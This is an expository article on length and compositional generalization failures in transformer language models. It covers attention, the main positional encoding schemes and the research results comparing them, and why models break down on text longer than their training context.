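# Length and compositional generalization failures in transformer language models

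## What length and compositional generalization are, and how they are tested

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. Compositional generalization is correct performance on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Researchers study both mainly in transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, because transformers often fail at them. A network that copies strings of eleven to fifteen symbols without a mistake can get every string of sixteen to twenty symbols wrong. People who have seen a few short words reversed can reverse a long one. The problem is still open. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes generalization to much longer inputs as hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

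### How a transformer processes a sequence

Text enters a transformer as tokens: words, pieces of words, or single digits. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave each layer an attention step and a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. In the attention step, the layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights. With one row per token,

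$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Language models also mask later tokens, so that each position averages only over itself and what came before it. From the final layer the network computes a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again.

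A transformer has a fixed number of layers, six in the original design. If it answers immediately, it therefore performs as many successive steps on a five-digit sum as on a five-hundred-digit one, whereas a recurrent network, which reads tokens one after another, performs more steps on longer inputs. A scratchpad avoids this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. Each written token adds another pass through the layers, with the earlier steps in view. In large language models, this is usually called chain of thought. It makes the output longer, which may itself exceed the training lengths. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned to write scratchpads lost accuracy on longer problems in much the same way as models without them.

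Attention without a mask cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because it computes an average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a second vector, called a positional encoding, to each token's vector to represent the token's position. They built it from sine and cosine waves, partly because they hoped it would work on sequences longer than those in training. The causal mask also provides some information about order, since the first token can attend only to itself and the tenth can attend to ten tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that the mask breaks the symmetry that otherwise hides order from the network. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) confirmed this in a trained model with no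 positional encoding. By the model's fourth layer, a small auxiliary network could predict a token's absolute position, out of 1,024, from the model's internal vectors.

### Definitions and scoring

The training support is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, including those that were not sampled. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) uses this set to define both kinds of generalization. A model trained on sequences of up to $T$ tokens achieves length generalization if it makes no error on sequences of any length from the same source. It achieves compositional generalization if it makes no error on any sequence of up to $T$ tokens in which each token occurs at its position in training, even if the full combination does not.

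Their example is multiplication. The training pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ fill a diamond inside the unit square, given by $|x_1-\tfrac12|+|x_2-\tfrac12|\le\tfrac12$. Every number between 0 and 1 appears in some training pair, but pairs from the corners of the square, such as (0.9, 0.9), do not appear. A network that generalizes compositionally still outputs 0.81 for that pair. Much of the older theory of distribution shift assumes that test inputs lie inside the training support, so it offers no guarantee for such pairs or for sequences longer than those in training.

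Experimenters apply these definitions loosely. They report accuracy at chosen longer lengths or on withheld combinations, and a "part" may be a word, a sentence structure, a function or a fact. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define length generalization as a property of the learning algorithm rather than of the trained model. This fits the evidence better, because the same design can succeed in one training run and fail in the next.

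Expressivity is whether some setting of a network's weights solves a task, and learnability is whether training finds such a setting. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes a recent shift in theoretical work from expressivity to learnability. Even on trivial tasks, training can miss a solution that exists. A transformer with one or two layers and a single attention unit can be constructed to copy a binary string, swap its two symbols or reverse it. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained networks of about that size on the same three tasks, and all of them failed on longer strings.

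The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as right only if every token agrees with the reference answer. It suits tasks with one right answer, but an output with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as complete nonsense. For translation, where many outputs are acceptable, researchers use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference.

### Two functions that agree up to length T

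Suppose the task is to add the numbers in a sequence, and no training sequence has more than five numbers. Let $f$ return the sum, and let $g$ return the sum for up to five numbers and the sum plus 0.2 for six or more. Both functions fit every training example perfectly. For example, both return 0.8 on (0.1, 0.4, 0.3). More examples with five or fewer numbers would not distinguish them, but on six copies of 0.5, $f$ returns 3.0 and $g$ returns 3.2.

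Ahuja and Mansouri make the general argument for deep sets, networks that transform each element separately, add up the results and transform the total, and then adapt it to transformers. If a network can represent enough different functions, these include both the true function $f$ and a function that equals $f$ up to length $T$ and $f+c$ beyond it. Both have the lowest possible training loss. The same argument applies to compositional generalization if the offset $c$ is added on unseen combinations instead.

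In Ahuja and Mansouri's experiment, the labels came from a small network plus a constant offset, which switched on after length 5 for deep sets ($c=0.2$) and after length 10 for transformers ($c=0.1$). The learners had the capacity to represent this jump, and they reproduced it when the training sequences ran past the critical length. The deep set's loss was then 0.001 on sequences below that length and 0.002 on sequences above it. When the training sequences all stopped short of the critical length, the loss was 0.0007 below it and 0.007 above it, because the network kept applying the function it had fitted, without the offset. Ahuja and Mansouri attribute this to a bias of training towards simple functions.

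Most people would have made the same wrong guess as the network. The experiment also doesn't prove that training would ever pick the function with the jump when the plain one is true. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that their argument shows only that a bad solution exists, and they leave open whether gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reaches one. But data up to length $T$ cannot determine which function is true, so the network's behaviour past $T$ depends on which of the functions that fit the data its architecture and training procedure tend to produce.

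A sufficiently restricted architecture can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the model is a deep set whose last step is a single layer with an invertible activation $\sigma$, so it computes $\sigma(A\sum_j\psi(x_j))$, and the true function has the same form, $\sigma(B\sum_j\phi(x_j))$. If the two agree on sufficiently varied sequences of length $T$, then $A\psi(x)=B\phi(x)+C$ for some constant $C$. Summing over the $T$ tokens gives $CT=0$, so $C=0$ and the two functions agree at every length. Ahuja and Mansouri prove a similar result for a simplified transformer. In their experiments, a small transformer with ordinary softmax attention, trained up to length 10, followed the true labels up to length 100. However, those labels came from a network with the same architecture as the trained model, a favourable condition that ordinary tasks do not guarantee.

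With less restricted networks, ordinary training does produce different functions that fit the same data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every acceptable string in training was properly nested, and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The test strings had equal numbers of both brackets in an impossible order, such as ")(". One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule does, and another mostly rejected them. A small third group, all with one layer, based their answers on the first bracket alone. That rule fails on half of the unacceptable training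 strings, so these networks cannot have been relying on it within the training distribution.

One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and the others towards counting. The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, also affected which rule a network learned.

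Length generalization varies between runs in the same way. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that models trained on identical data from different initial weights had stable accuracy within the training lengths but highly variable accuracy beyond them. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found the same variation in long addition. Training duration also matters. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance beyond the training length peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps with standard weight decay and then got worse. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps and then also declined.

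If more examples of the same lengths don't resolve the ambiguity, longer examples should help more. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) finds that, for transformers that compute with fixed numerical precision, increasing the training length can be exponentially more efficient than increasing the number of samples.

### Early demonstrations in string editing and translation

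In an early, simple demonstration, Variš and Bojar (*Sequence Length is a Domain*, 2021) trained a separate small transformer for each of six editing operations. They used 28,000 binary strings of length 11 to 15 for training and scored the models by exact match on strings of other lengths.

| Operation | Length 0–10 | Length 11–15 (trained) | Length 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
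| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Remove the last symbol | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Remove the first symbol | 52.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Add a symbol at the start | 41.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Reverse the string | 0.0% | 84.4% | 0.0% |

The left-hand column is more surprising because a string of eight symbols is no harder to copy than one of twelve, whereas longer strings might be inherently harder.

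Variš and Bojar then tested English–Czech translation. They grouped the training sentences by the length of the Czech side (1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20, and so on) and trained one model per group. Each model did best on test sentences whose translations fell within its training range, and worse on shorter and longer ones, because its outputs stayed near the length it was trained on. Given a sentence about a company that had closed its headquarters in the Žižkov district more than six years ago, the model trained on the shortest group left out the place and the date, while the model trained on translations of 51 to 60 tokens translated the sentence twice. On the shortest test sentences, the model trained on 71 to 80 tokens produced up to ten times too much text. Its group was also by far the smallest, with 0.4 million sentence pairs against 30.9 million in the shortest group, so a lack of training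 data may explain part of its poor quality.

Variš and Bojar tested whether the failures on long translations came from length itself or from the dependencies between distant words that long sentences also contain. They joined short sentence pairs into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens. Models trained on these did about as well on long test sentences as a model trained on genuine long sentences, except when the joined pieces had at most ten tokens each. Length itself therefore accounted for much of the failure. Increasing model size did not fix the problem in a different setting. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* fine-tuned pretrained models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters to tell whether a bit string has an odd number of ones, and the models differed little in how they handled longer strings.

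### Stopping early and computing wrongly

An exact-match score of zero on longer strings does not show what went wrong. The model may have produced correct symbols but then produced the special marker that ends its output too soon. To check for this, Zavoral and colleagues trained one-layer networks on copying, flipping (swapping the two symbols) and reversing binary strings of 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 symbols. They checked separately whether an output was too short and whether it matched the beginning of the right answer.

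Errors rose sharply once the strings exceeded the training range. When copying and flipping, the networks mostly produced correct prefixes that ended too early. When reversing, they got the prefixes wrong too. The first symbol of a reversed string is the last symbol of the input, so the network must start by finding a position it never handled in training. Zavoral and colleagues point out that the comparison is weakened because the known hand-built solution for reversal needs two layers and their networks had one.

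A second version of the tasks padded every output to 70 symbols, so that ending a result early no longer meant ending the output. The networks still cut their results short and switched to padding, so the end marker was not the cause. They had learned how long a result usually is, as well as how to produce one. With shorter strings, this knowledge caused a different error. A result of 10 symbols needs 60 padding symbols, but the networks had never seen more than 39, and they often stopped before reaching 70. In networks trained on only one task, the copied or flipped part was still usually right, which is better than the results in the left-hand column of the table above. Longer training may explain some of the difference, since these networks went through their data up to 400 times rather than 100, and the ability to handle shorter strings mostly emerged late.

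Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the end marker to test whether the network could have continued correctly. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, had already run such a test on SCAN, a set of simple commands to be turned into sequences of actions. They set the probability of the end marker to zero and cut the output at the correct length. For transformers trained on up to 22 actions, exact match on longer sequences rose from 0.00 to 0.53, so the remaining errors need another explanation. For those trained on up to 36 actions, it rose from 0.00 to 1.00, which means they had originally scored zero only because they stopped at the wrong point. In German–English translation, Newman and colleagues also removed the end marker from training. This did not consistently improve results, perhaps because natural sentences contain other clues to their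 length.

### Learned limits and hard limits

Some models cannot process an input beyond a certain size. A network that stores a separately learned vector for each of 1,024 positions has none for position 1,025, and providers cap the number of tokens that a commercial model will read or write. No such limit caused the string-editing networks to fail. Those trained with padding regularly wrote 70 symbols but failed to copy a string of 45.

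Large language models of 2024 and 2025 also wrote shorter texts than they could. Most of the models in *WritingBench* (2025) kept their answers to about 3,000 tokens, and *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models' performance on very long texts often differed substantially from what their claimed maximum output lengths implied. *LongWriter* (2024) traced the gap to the fine-tuning data. It fine-tuned one model on three versions of a dataset, with outputs capped at 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, and the longest text the model would produce rose with the length of the longest training example. Generating more training texts with existing models did not help, because those texts had the same length limit.

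## Five ways of encoding position, compared on the same tasks

Training on inputs of limited length does not determine how a network will handle longer ones, and positional encoding is one of the design choices that affect this. By 2023 new language models were moving to rotary encoding, and researchers had mostly compared encodings by how well models predicted ordinary text. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) instead used ten synthetic tasks with right and wrong answers to compare four common encodings with a transformer that had none. The transformer without positional encoding performed best.

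### The formulas

The encodings differ in how they bring position into the attention score $q_t^\top k_i$, the dot product of the query at position $t$ and the key at position $i$.

Absolute embeddings add a position vector $p_i$ to the token's own vector $e_i$ before the first layer. The first-layer score is then

$$\big(W_Q(e_t+p_t)\big)^\top W_K(e_i+p_i),$$

where the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn a vector into a query and a key. GPT-3's learned position vectors stop at the end of its fixed window. The original transformer's waves, $p_i=[\sin\omega_1 i,\cos\omega_1 i,\sin\omega_2 i,\cos\omega_2 i,\dots]$, yield a vector for any position. But a network trained on 40 positions has never processed the vector for position 41, and nothing in training determined how its layers should respond to it.

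T5, a language model from Google, has a relative bias: a learned number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The score is

$$q_t^\top k_i+b_{\text{bucket}(t-i)}.$$

T5 has 32 such numbers. Each distance from 0 to 15 has its own, longer distances share numbers in increasingly wide groups (52 to 58 share one, for example), and all distances beyond 128 share the last. A distance that never occurred in training can therefore get a number learned from slightly shorter distances.

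ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, subtracts a fixed penalty that grows with distance:

$$q_t^\top k_i-m\,(t-i).$$

The slope $m$ differs between attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The steepest slope lowers the attention score of a token 20 positions back by 10, which divides the token's weight by about 22,000. The shallowest lowers the score by only 0.08, so the token keeps most of its weight. On longer inputs, the penalty keeps growing linearly with distance, so heads with steep slopes give the additional tokens almost no weight. Kazemnejad and colleagues point to earlier work that reproduced ALiBi's results on long texts by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens.

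RoPE, the rotary encoding, splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position. If $R^{\alpha}$ is a rotation by $\alpha$, then

$$(R^{t\theta}q_t)^\top R^{i\theta}k_i=q_t^\top R^{(i-t)\theta}k_i,$$

so only the distance between the tokens affects the score. Each pair has its own angle $\theta$. A slow pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token reaches 0.4 radians at a distance of 40. A distance of 80 gives 0.8 radians, an angle that never occurred in training.

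NoPE adds no positional term, so the attention score is $q_t^\top k_i$. A longer input therefore introduces no new position vectors, distances or angles, but each token past the training length averages over more tokens than any token did in training.

### The 2023 comparison

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained separate models from scratch for each combination of task and encoding, using three random seeds per combination. The models were decoder-only transformers with about 107 million parameters, which generate output from left to right under a causal mask. For absolute embeddings, they used the sinusoidal version.

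Eight of the ten tasks were copying, reversing, addition, sorting, summing digits modulo 10, evaluating polynomials, parity (whether a bit string has an even number of ones) and LEGO (following a chain of variable assignments). Training lengths for these tasks ran up to $L=20$ and test lengths up to $2L=40$. Length meant the number of words in copying, digits in addition and terms in a polynomial. The other two tasks were SCAN and PCFG, existing datasets of artificial commands that were already split into shorter training examples and longer test examples.

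On most tasks, every encoding was near perfect up to length 20, and differences appeared at longer lengths. To summarize these differences, Kazemnejad and colleagues ranked the five models on each task and averaged the reciprocal of each model's rank across tasks. Scores could range from 0.2 for an encoding that always came last to 1 for one that always came first.

| Encoding | Models that used it | Mean reciprocal rank |
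|---|---|---|
| NoPE | – | 0.69 |
| T5's relative bias | T5 | 0.55 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 0.50 |
| RoPE | PaLM, LLaMA | 0.33 |
| Absolute (waves) | original transformer | 0.22 |

RoPE ranked lower than expected. Its attention scores depend on relative distance, and researchers believed that relative encodings extrapolate better than absolute ones, but in these tests it behaved more like the absolute encoding. T5's bias came closest to NoPE, but it can make a model almost twice as slow as one with absolute embeddings. The ranking only compares the encodings with each other, so one can come first on a task even if it gets most of the long examples wrong.

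Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three larger models, one each with RoPE, NoPE and ALiBi, on computer code in stretches of 1,024 tokens. Each had 1.3 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens, with 1,024 tokens of context, RoPE was slightly ahead at 2.15, against 2.19 for NoPE and 2.23 for ALiBi. With 1,400 tokens of context, RoPE's perplexity rose to 252, while NoPE's was 2.12 and ALiBi's was 2.31. At still longer contexts, ALiBi was steadier than NoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues caution against reading much into ALiBi's good perplexity, because predicting ordinary text depends mostly on nearby words, which ALiBi favours.

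### How a causal mask supplies position

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that the order information in the causal mask is enough to recover exact positions, provided that every sequence begins with a special start token. Their construction uses one attention head in the first layer and then any head in a later layer:

1. The first head gives every token the same key, so all its scores are equal. The token at position $t$ can attend to $t$ tokens, counting itself and the start token, and puts a weight of $1/t$ on each.
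2. The same head gives the start token the value 1 and every other token the value 0. The weighted average at position $t$ is then exactly $1/t$, for example 1/4 at the fourth position and 1/10 at the tenth.
3. The feed-forward network turns $1/t$ into $t$ and stores it in the token's vector.
4. In a later layer, the query includes the entries $(1,-t)$ and the key includes $(i,1)$. Multiplying them adds $i-t$ to the score, which is ALiBi's distance penalty with a slope of 1.

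Without the mask, every position would get the same fraction.

The proof is only about expressivity. To find out what training produces, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran the trained models on the same SCAN examples and compared their attention patterns. NoPE's patterns were most similar to those of T5's relative bias and least similar to those of absolute embeddings and RoPE. NoPE therefore seems to learn some form of relative position by itself.

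The construction also shows why NoPE might fail on long inputs. The fractions 1/20 and 1/21 differ by 0.0024, but 1/40 and 1/41 differ by only 0.0006. On longer inputs, a network trained up to length 20 has to distinguish fractions that are smaller and closer together than any in training.

### What a scratchpad adds

Writing out intermediate steps in a scratchpad could make the encoding less important, since each step deals with only a small piece of the problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on the mathematical and reasoning tasks. To add 53726 and 1917, for instance, a model first wrote that 6 and 7 make 13, that the digit is 3 and the carry 1, and that 5372 and 191 remain. A full step included its input, the computation, the result, the updated carry and the remaining problem, while other versions left some of these out. Because scratchpads make sequences very long, the researchers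 lowered the training limit from 20 to 8 so that the sequences would fit into memory.

The scratchpad helped only with addition, whatever the encoding or format, and the best format differed between encodings. Even with written steps, a model still needs an encoding that extrapolates. Earlier work on fine-tuned scratchpads had also produced disappointing results.

The full format is partly redundant, since a model can find the remaining digits in the original question instead of copying them at every step. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore checked where the addition models attended while writing. The models with NoPE and T5's bias, which were also the most accurate, attended to both nearby and distant tokens. Those with ALiBi attended mainly to nearby tokens, while those with RoPE and absolute embeddings spread their attention more evenly.

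### Randomized positions

When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned their three larger models on the small tasks, all the encodings performed the same. These models had already processed sequences of 1,024 tokens, far longer than the tasks required. If unfamiliar positions are the problem, exposing models to large position numbers may help, even without training on long sequences.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, number the tokens at random. At each training step, they draw as many different whole numbers as the sequence has tokens, from a range such as 1 to 2,048, and sort them. A five-token sequence might get the positions 112, 480, 973, 1,310 and 1,987 instead of 1 to 5. The gaps between the numbers keep changing, but their order always matches the order of the tokens, so the network has to rely on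 order. A test sequence of 500 tokens gets 500 sorted numbers from the same range. The method works with any encoding that starts from position numbers, including sinusoidal encodings, ALiBi and RoPE.

Ruoss and colleagues trained on lengths 1 to 40 and tested on lengths 41 to 500, on fifteen tasks. For each encoding and task, they reported the best of thirty runs. The best randomized encoding beat the best ordinary one by an average of 12.0 percentage points. The following results are for a learned relative encoding, on tasks where guessing scores 50%:

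| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomized positions |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a doubled string | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse a string | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate a string | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Add binary numbers | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Multiply binary numbers | 52.2% | 50.1% |

Unfamiliar positions therefore explain most of the failure at reversal, but parity and multiplication must have another obstacle. On the missing-symbol task, the network with randomized positions passed 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than one trained directly on sequences of up to 500 tokens. However, the designer must choose the range of positions in advance, and if it is far too wide, most of the position numbers will rarely come up in training.

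In the same experiments, Ruoss and colleagues also tested networks without positional encoding, and these scored close to chance on most tasks. The transformers were encoder-only and had no causal mask from which to infer token order, so this result does not contradict the 2023 ranking.

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, replaced whole-number positions with random fractions between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1,000. At test time the fractions are evenly spaced, so the method can number inputs of any length. With RoPE, this version averaged 83.7% accuracy on copying beyond the training lengths. The test positions still had to be distributed like the training positions. When Shimizu and colleagues drew the training fractions from a bell curve but left the test fractions evenly spaced, accuracy dropped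 to 0.0%. It recovered to 81.9% when they spaced the test fractions to match the bell curve.

### Later tests of the ranking

Shimizu and colleagues repeated six of the tasks from the 2023 comparison, and their random fractions did at least as well as NoPE on all six. In copying, NoPE scored only about 20% at 1.5 times the training length, while waves with random fractions scored about 80% at twice the training length.

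Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, ran an independent comparison with small four-layer models. One task was copying. Another was induction, in which the model must find the earlier occurrence of a symbol and output the symbol that followed it. Training inputs had up to 50 symbols. The third task, flip-flop, mixes instructions to write a bit, to ignore a bit and to read, and the model must recall the bit that was written last. Its two test sets keep the input length at 512 symbols. In the sparse set nearly all the instructions are "ignore", so the last written bit is usually far back. In the dense set few of them are, so many written bits compete. The models got at least 99.9% of examples right within the training distribution. Outside it, the shares of fully correct answers were:

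| Encoding | Copy, 50–100 | Induction, 50–100 | Flip-flop, dense | Flip-flop, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 12.4% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Absolute (learned) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 90.6% |
| Relative bias | 3.1% | 0.0% | 41.2% | 70.5% |
| RoPE | 4.4% | 7.9% | 100.0% | 72.8% |
| Randomized (learned) | 27.0% | 45.4% | 12.6% | 86.9% |

On copying and induction, NoPE again beat the other three ordinary encodings but failed on most examples. The randomized encoding did better on average, though its induction results varied widely between seeds. All five encodings scored zero beyond 100 symbols.

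RoPE can generalize poorly even when the test positions are familiar. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the input at 256 tokens, so every test position also occurred in training. Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was 15 to 25 tokens in training and shorter or longer in the test. NoPE generalized best to new delays and RoPE worst, with ALiBi in between. Training a second copying task alongside the first could reduce accuracy on the trained delays with NoPE and ALiBi, but not with RoPE.

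Results for RoPE vary across other tests. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that language models with RoPE can go only about 10% past their training length. Yet in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a single RoPE layer stayed near perfect well beyond its training lengths on a simple task, while the same layer with learned absolute positions collapsed at the first unseen length. RoPE also consistently beat NoPE in *Extrapolation by Association*, where the model trained on short examples of one task together with longer examples of a related one.

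NoPE does not always outperform even the older alternatives. In *How Do Position Encodings Affect Length Generalization?*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave transformers pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function and asked them to predict the output for a new input. For linear functions, NoPE's errors began to rise at about twice the training length. ALiBi and FIRE, which learns how attention should change with distance, were the steadiest across the tasks the models could learn.

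Later results only partly support NoPE's first place in 2023. On copying and similar tasks in decoder-only models, it remains a strong baseline and usually beats absolute embeddings. But it is not a general solution to length generalization, and another encoding does better on several tasks.

### Why the best encoding depends on the task

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared nine encodings on a broader set of tasks and also found that different tasks need different encodings. The flip-flop results show one reason. In the sparse set, the model has to find a rare "write" instruction wherever it is, and NoPE can search by content without interference from distance. In the dense set, there are many "write" instructions and only the latest matters, so the model has to tell precisely which is nearest. RoPE makes this possible at short range,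 but it can attend to the wrong tokens at distances that were rare in training. Opper and colleagues argue that ordinary attention handles content and distance separately, so one can override the other. Their mechanism first removes irrelevant tokens, then counts distance only among those that remain. It solved both flip-flop sets and copied strings of 200 to 300 symbols with 98.2% accuracy.

A preference for recent tokens can also help or hurt, depending on the task. ALiBi did well in the function-learning experiments, even though it favoured the latest examples and every example was equally informative. The latest examples were probably enough, since a linear function with 20 inputs needs only about 20 examples and further ones add little. In arithmetic, however, the model must match digits that are far apart, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ALiBi's penalty on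 distant tokens suppresses these links.

Encoding position can hurt performance when order doesn't matter. In one task that Ruoss and colleagues tested, networks had to follow steps around a ring, where the end point is the same whatever order the steps come in. On longer inputs, networks without a position encoding averaged 61.9%, while those with the best ordinary encoding reached only 37.6%.

The way a problem is written can change which encoding does better. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to track five coloured balls as their owners swapped them. Training examples had 2 to 10 swaps. When a single token stood for each swap, models with NoPE got 90.6% of examples with 11 to 19 swaps right, and models with wave-based absolute positions got 18.0%. When a short sentence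 described each swap, models with NoPE failed completely, even at the lengths they had trained on. Models with the absolute encoding got every example right at those lengths, but only 0.3% with 11 to 19 swaps. The network has to parse each sentence before it can apply the swap, and NoPE apparently gave it too little information about which words belonged together.

A designer who knows the task can match the encoding to its structure. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025), the model had to find the part of a nested expression to solve next. Counting positions from the right gave 99.9% accuracy at length 20, compared with 96% for ALiBi. The final system still used ALiBi, because counting from the right changes every earlier token's position each time the model writes a new one. Abacus embeddings and position coupling adapt the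 numbering to addition, and 2D-RoPE adapts it to copying.

A general language model needs one design for all these tasks. RoPE has become the default, and *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) suggests that this is partly because it outperformed ALiBi in later comparisons. Some mixed designs still use the idea behind NoPE. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) lists methods that remove RoPE after training or leave some of its slowest pairs unrotated.

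## Reading text longer than the trained context window

A language model's context window is the longest stretch of text that it handled in training. Models with RoPE can break down beyond it, even though RoPE encodes relative distance. Meta's LLaMA models, released in 2023, have a window of 2,048 tokens. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA model on books. It was 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of context and over 1,000 with 4,096, which is about as bad as an untrained model. Beyond the window, the model could not use even nearby text, such as evidence at token 2,900 for a question at token 3,000.

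As the text grows, some of RoPE's rotation angles leave the range that occurred in training, and attention spreads over more tokens. These two problems need different fixes.

### Rotation angles outside the trained range

Of the pairs of numbers that RoPE rotates in LLaMA, the fastest turns by one radian per token, so in 2,048 tokens it makes about 326 full turns and passes through every angle many times. Another pair turns by only 0.001 radians per token. For two tokens at distance $r$, this pair contributes

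$$a\cos(0.001\,r)+b\sin(0.001\,r)$$

to the attention score, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the content of the tokens. Up to a distance of 2,048, the angle stays below 2.05 radians and the sine is never negative. At 4,096 the angle is 4.10 radians and the sine is −0.82. Suppose an attention head has learned to favour distant tokens of some kind, with $a=0$ and $b=2$. At a distance of 2,048, the pair adds 1.78 to the score. At 4,096 it subtracts 1.63, so the token gets about one thirtieth of the weight that the same token would get at 2,048. The head now suppresses what it had learned to look for.

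Scores that are too high may do more damage. Chen, Wong and colleagues fitted a RoPE score curve to random points and found that it stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048, but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. Scores that large would explain the lost evidence at token 2,900. At token 3,000, everything before token 952 is farther away than any token was in training, and a single huge score there would take nearly all the attention weight. However, the curve was not fitted to LLaMA's own scores, and it extrapolated much better when the fit penalized large coefficients.

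*RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* provides more direct evidence that slow pairs, those that do not complete a full turn within the training length, contribute to failures on longer text. With RoPE's usual settings and a window of 4,096 tokens, 18 of 64 pairs are slow. The paper compares billion-parameter models that differ only in their positional encoding. Late in the window, between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, the models with an explicit encoding all had a perplexity between 17.2 and 17.5. Between tokens 8,000 and 16,000, RoPE's perplexity exceeded 450, even in a version with slower rotations intended for long text. HoPE, a variant that leaves the slow pairs unrotated, stayed near 19.

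NoPE has no rotation angles, yet its perplexity rose above 450. Unfamiliar angles therefore cannot be the only reason transformers fail on long text.

### Attention spread over more tokens

Softmax weights sum to one, so each additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score that is $\Delta$ higher than the scores of the other $n-1$ tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

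$$w(n)=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+(n-1)}=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The relevant token keeps at least half of the weight until $n$ reaches about $e^{\Delta}$. For much longer inputs, its weight is close to $e^{\Delta}/n$, so doubling the length halves the weight.

The gap $\Delta$ cannot keep growing with the text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention must eventually spread out in any ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary. The scores stay within fixed bounds however long the text is, because a finite vocabulary limits the possible inputs, the feed-forward layers are continuous, and attention only averages what it receives. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight is at most $e^{\delta}/n$.

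How soon this matters depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2B model on about 4,000 tokens of code and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average gap was 5.69. Even if the relevant token had the highest score and all the others had the lowest, that gap would give it only 75% of the weight among 100 tokens, 23% among 1,000 and 0.3% among 100,000. The widest gap in any head was 14.78, which would give the token 96% of the weight among 100,000. The theorem holds for every head, but some heads may stay sharp at any length people use in practice.

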